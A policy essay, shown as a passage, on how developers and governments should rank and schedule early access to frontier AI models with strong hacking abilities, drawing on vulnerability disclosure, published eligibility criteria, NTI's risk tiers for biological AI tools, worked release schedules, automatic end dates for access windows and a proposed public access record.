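| The producer's right to publish the first full analysis (Toronto) | Unsuitable | It would let a developer be the first to judge its own product's safety |
| A ban on sharing data with anyone who hasn't signed the licence (HapMap) | Unsuitable | Evaluators couldn't publish the evidence for their conclusions |

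## In what order access should be given

Genomics projects offer good rules for vetting users and ending restrictions, but they help less with deciding who should get access first, because many of them only had to choose between members and everyone else. In 2026, several organisations proposed ways to rank those seeking access to frontier AI models. They generally wanted published rules to replace private decisions, though some of those proposing the rules stood to benefit from them.

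### Responsible Advanced Access

In 2026, Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, published a paper on what it calls Responsible Advanced Access. Its four authors work for Comcast, an American cable and internet company that runs critical infrastructure. They argue that no single company should decide who gets early access to models with strong hacking abilities.

They base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling newly found software flaws. Before this practice existed, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, while vendors denied the flaws or treated the researchers as attackers. In the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre, CERT/CC, and other organisations later helped to develop common standards. A typical case now works like this:

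1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a fix. If several vendors are affected, the coordinator can warn them all.
3. The vendor releases the fix, and the researcher publishes the details, customarily after 90 days.

The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to act. Some finders also reserve the right to disclose a flaw without the vendor's consent. For example, OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, lets the company warn third parties or the public in certain circumstances.

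The Comcast authors want a public framework for early access to answer five questions:

- **Who is eligible?** They favour organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology is especially likely to produce useful findings.
- **What must participants do?** They should keep the model secure, test in a structured way and share lessons promptly.
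- **How should access expand?** It should grow in phases, so that repairs begin before the abilities spread.
- **Who coordinates?** They suggest existing public-private bodies, including a telecommunications advisory committee for which one of the authors has led a working group.
- **Who defines the rules?** They call for clear usage terms and penalties, but don't name a rule-maker.

These are the right questions, although the paper doesn't set a length for any phase. Its eligibility test would also benefit Comcast, since communications companies were poorly represented in Project Glasswing's first group. This is a reason to have someone other than likely recipients apply the test, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

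The comparison with vulnerability disclosure is weaker on enforcement. A researcher can publish a flaw if the vendor does nothing, but a company waiting for a model has no similar way to put pressure on its developer. Early access therefore needs a deadline that binds the developer. It also needs limits on what recipients can do, because a model can search anyone's software for new flaws, while a vulnerability report concerns a particular one.

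### Published criteria and independent assessors

The most specific criteria come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October policy memo by Mingyan Liu. Executive Order 14409 doesn't define who can be a trusted partner. Liu proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria after a public consultation, and suggests four:

- The organisation has a record of helping a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific use for early access.
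- It can protect the model.
- The public security benefit matches the commercial advantage it would gain.
- It logs its use of the model and accepts responsibility for it.

Applicants could have a commercial relationship with the developer, but could not be chosen because of it. Amazon or Google, for example, could qualify through their work on critical systems, but their investments in Anthropic would not count in their favour. Officials would also re-evaluate partners periodically.

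Liu bases the case for published criteria on an earlier government programme, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Its first members in 2021 were mostly large cloud and security companies, and it never published clear membership criteria. The advisory committee of the agency that ran it eventually recommended more transparency about how to join.

Liu also objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing and that the NSA's director make the final decision. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations, or between $1 million and $5 million each, including setup.

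These centres would be independent of AI developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. They could catch technical mistakes, but would be less able to resist pressure from officials who wanted a particular result. They would also assess only models, so someone independent would still need to hear appeals from organisations that the government or a developer refused as partners.

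The government had not published its framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the issues still unresolved. One was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until officials settle this, a developer can't be sure whether or when British testers may start work.

### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

The NTI framework of January 2026 starts with the tool's risk instead of the applicant's importance. It divides biological AI tools into four levels and sets different conditions for downloading the full model and for using it through a hosted API.

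| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
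| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

From level 2 up, hosting lowers the requirement by one level, because the provider can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. At level 2, a working institutional email address may be enough to download a tool. At level 4, the provider checks the user's identity, scientific background and project plans, and may contact a colleague who knows about the project. For levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users from passing the model on.

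The same principle would help with frontier models. A small hospital group that couldn't safely hold a copy of a model might still be able to use a closely monitored hosted version. NTI's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions, especially over those in poorer countries. NTI therefore recommends being flexible about evidence, for example by accepting a reasonable explanation from an applicant with no publications.

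The levels are still rough. A month after the framework appeared, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Six ways to rank claimants

The proposals and existing practices draw on at least six principles, which favour different groups.

| Principle | Who goes first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Defenders whose repairs would protect the most people | Nobody can estimate the benefit precisely |
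| Need for independent checking | Government testers and external evaluators | It gives no order among defenders |
| Contribution | Organisations that supplied data, tests or expertise | Past help may have little to do with present need |
| Ability to keep the model secure | Large companies and government agencies | It excludes small organisations that may need the most help |
| Fairness between competitors | All qualified rivals at the same time | More users create more chances of a leak |
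| Payment | The richest customers | Willingness to pay is a poor guide to public benefit |

BSA, the software industry's trade group, combines several of these in *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, published in September. The paper proposes judging applicants on stewardship (trustworthiness and ownership), capability (skill and resources) and impact (how many people would benefit). BSA wants an overall judgement instead of a formula, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement when the three conflict.

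Security and harm prevention often conflict. Suppose a volunteer team that maintains widely used encryption software and a large payment company both want the last remaining place in an early-access programme. The volunteers would use the model to fix flaws that could be expected to harm 400,000 people, and the company would fix flaws that could be expected to harm 100,000. But the volunteers have a 1% chance of leaking access, compared with 0.1% for the company. The volunteers therefore rank first by harm prevented but second by security.

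The better choice depends on how many people a leak would harm. If a leak would harm 10 million people, the risk from giving the volunteers access amounts to 100,000 people harmed on average, so their access still protects a net 300,000, compared with 90,000 for the company's. If a leak would harm 50 million, the volunteers' access harms on average 100,000 more people than it protects, while the company's still protects a net 50,000.

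A safer kind of access could change the order again. Anthropic's Claude Security, for instance, gives customers a list of flaws without letting them instruct the model directly. If a similar service cut the volunteers' leak risk to 0.1%, they would protect a net 350,000 people even in the worse case.

Security is more useful as a minimum standard than as a way to rank applicants, and the standard should depend on what each applicant will be able to do with the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) takes a similar approach to outside evaluators. It matches each kind of access to seven risks, including model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure, and recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

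Government testers and evaluators should get access first, because they check the model independently and their findings can still change the launch. Among defenders, those who can prevent the most harm should come first. Fairness requires giving equally qualified competitors access at the same time. Contribution could break a tie, but payment should not affect access for safety or defence.

### A schedule, worked through

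The executive order allows the government up to 30 days, and the European code suggests 20 business days for evaluators, which is 28 calendar days if there are no holidays. The order sets no period for defenders, so the following schedule assumes 30 days.

| Group | One after another | Government and evaluators together |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Days 1 to 30 | Days 1 to 30 |
| External evaluators | Days 31 to 58 | Days 1 to 28 |
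| Cyber defenders | Days 59 to 88 | Days 31 to 60 |
| General availability | Day 89 | Day 61 |

With releases 49 days apart, 88 days is about 1.8 release cycles and 60 days is about 1.2. Both periods are longer than the roughly six weeks OpenAI spent on government previews and limited customer access for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and GPT-5.5 on April 23, 49 days later, according to Epoch AI. If it had instead begun the 88-day sequence on those dates, the public would have received GPT-5.4 on June 1 and GPT-5.5 on July 20. The releases would still have been 49 days apart, but government testers would already have had GPT-5.5 for 39 days when the public got GPT-5.4. Under the 60-day schedule, they would have had it for 11 days.

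Ordinary customers and independent researchers would bear most of the delay. A researcher who needed three months after general release would finish about six months after the 88-day sequence began. By then, three newer models could already be in testing. The developer would lose sales, although its staff could keep using the model. The approved defenders would lose little, and some would gain an advantage over competitors.

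Developers can avoid much of this delay by starting outside tests before a model is ready to launch. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced its limited release, long enough for both the government's 30 days and the evaluators' 28. Only the defenders' 30 days would then delay the public launch. Developers could skip that stage for models below a set level of hacking ability, so most releases would have no extra wait.

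Running all three stages together would take 30 days, but defenders would receive the model before testers knew whether it was safe to hand over. Giving defenders access on day 16 would bring the total to 45 days, just inside the 49-day cycle. However, the developer would be relying on about two weeks of test results, roughly half the time that the European code suggests for evaluators. For a model with a large jump in ability, the 60-day schedule is safer.

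A few vetted safety researchers could start with the defenders on day 31, which would let them finish a three-month study a month earlier. Commercial partners should wait for general availability unless they also qualify as defenders. Ordinary product previews are fine for models that don't need a defenders' stage.

### Ending a window automatically

A defenders' window needs an end date, or a developer could keep favoured companies ahead indefinitely. The cancer consortium ended its embargo at the earliest of several events, and a similar rule could end a defenders' window when any of these happened:

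- An external evaluator published a report finding that the public version's safeguards were adequate.
- Thirty days passed.
- A rival model with equal hacking ability became generally available.

These invented dates show how the rule would work for a window that opened on September 1.

| Favourable evaluation published | Equal rival becomes public | Window ends | Deciding event |
|---|---|---|---|
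| September 18 | Not before October | September 18 | Evaluation |
| October 10 | September 9 | September 9 | Rival model |
| October 10 | Not before October | October 1 | Fixed date |

The evaluation has to be favourable, since a report that the safeguards had failed would be a reason to wait. In that case, a regulator or independent panel could allow one extension of up to 30 days and publish its reason. The developer shouldn't make that decision, because its favoured partners might benefit from the delay. A developer with the right to review the evaluator's report could also delay its publication to prolong those partners' advantage, but the fixed date limits how much the developer could gain.

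The rule about rivals must compare models on the ability that makes them dangerous. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 on its general index and gave GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released 47 days earlier, 161.3. A rule based on general ability would have ended an early-access window for Fable 5 before it opened, even if Fable 5 had been much better at hacking. The margins of error were also far larger than the difference between the scores. An independent evaluator should therefore decide whether two models are equal, using cyber tests chosen in advance.

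BSA also wants restrictions to end promptly once equal or nearly equal systems are available, and applicants to be told how long the restricted phase is expected to last. Its members could build products sooner under such a rule, but outsiders would benefit too.

If a developer still considers a model too dangerous to sell to the public when the early access period ends, it should open applications to every organisation that meets the published criteria. It should do the same for versions with reduced safeguards, which the public may never get. Early members would then lose their exclusive advantage without the developer having to give the model to everyone.

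### A one-page access record

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has followed such rules unless it publishes who had access. A short record for each model could contain these items:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and which safeguards were active |
| Recipient | The organisation's name, or its type and country if naming it would create a security risk |
| Purpose | Testing, defence, research or commercial preview |
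| Dates | The planned and actual start and end |
| Depth | Black-box, grey-box or white-box access, and any internal information supplied |
| Decision | Who approved access and under which published criterion |
| Ties | Investments, contracts, payments and free credits, in either direction |
| Publication | Who could review or block the findings, and whether they did |
| Ending | The event that ended the window, and the reason for any extension |
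| Totals | Applications, approvals, refusals and known breaches, by type of organisation and country |

For a programme with 200 members, the developer could group those with identical terms on one line and attach a list of names. It should publish the record when it announces a limited release, then update it when the model becomes generally available. An independent auditor could check a full version that includes any names the developer withheld.

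Evaluators such as METR already publish much of this information about their own access. Adding the number of days to a public record would take a few minutes and reveal nothing about how the model works.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order's classified decisions with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Regulators in those fields use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. A record of who got access would protect applicants less than a right to go to court, but it would let a refused applicant check whether a similar competitor was accepted, which is now very hard to do.

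### Delay, incumbents and open weights

The schedule would still delay some models, and many flaws would remain unpatched at the end of a 30-day window for defenders. More than six weeks after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The wait is probably worthwhile when a model is much better at attacks than anything on sale, but not when it is only slightly better.

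A voluntary order of access also risks becoming compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, describes the executive order's scheme as an involuntary licensing system in practice. Published criteria and automatic end dates would reduce officials' power to reward or punish companies. They could also make the system easier to keep permanently, so Congress should decide whether officials may block a launch and what appeal a company has.

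Large companies could still dominate the process. BSA counts scale, resources and operational maturity in an applicant's favour, and the Federation of American Scientists' criteria require strong security. Big technology companies will usually do better on both sets of criteria, so publishing criteria could end up justifying much the same partners as before.

Developers could counter this by reserving some places for small organisations, offering them safer hosted tools, and paying engineers to fix what the tools find. People with no stake in the outcome should decide difficult applications. The totals in the access record would show whether small organisations were getting access. If 90% of large companies were accepted but only 10% of small ones, developers would need to review the criteria.

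Open-weight developers are the hardest problem, because they can publish a model whenever they choose. Epoch AI found that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. If that gap began when a closed model was ready, an 88-day wait before public sale would leave the model on sale for only about a month before an open rival caught up, compared with about three months after a 30-day wait. The lead could be longer, since some rivals learn from a closed model's answers and would have to wait for its launch.

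American open-weight developers should face the same ability threshold as closed ones, and finish outside testing before they release the weights. Foreign developers may ignore any American rule. If one of them released an equally capable model, the rule about rivals would end the defenders' window at once, because defenders outside the programme would need the restricted model immediately. Their remaining protection would be the patches the early group had already shared. The early group should therefore begin with the software that the most people depend on, and release each fix as soon as it is ready.
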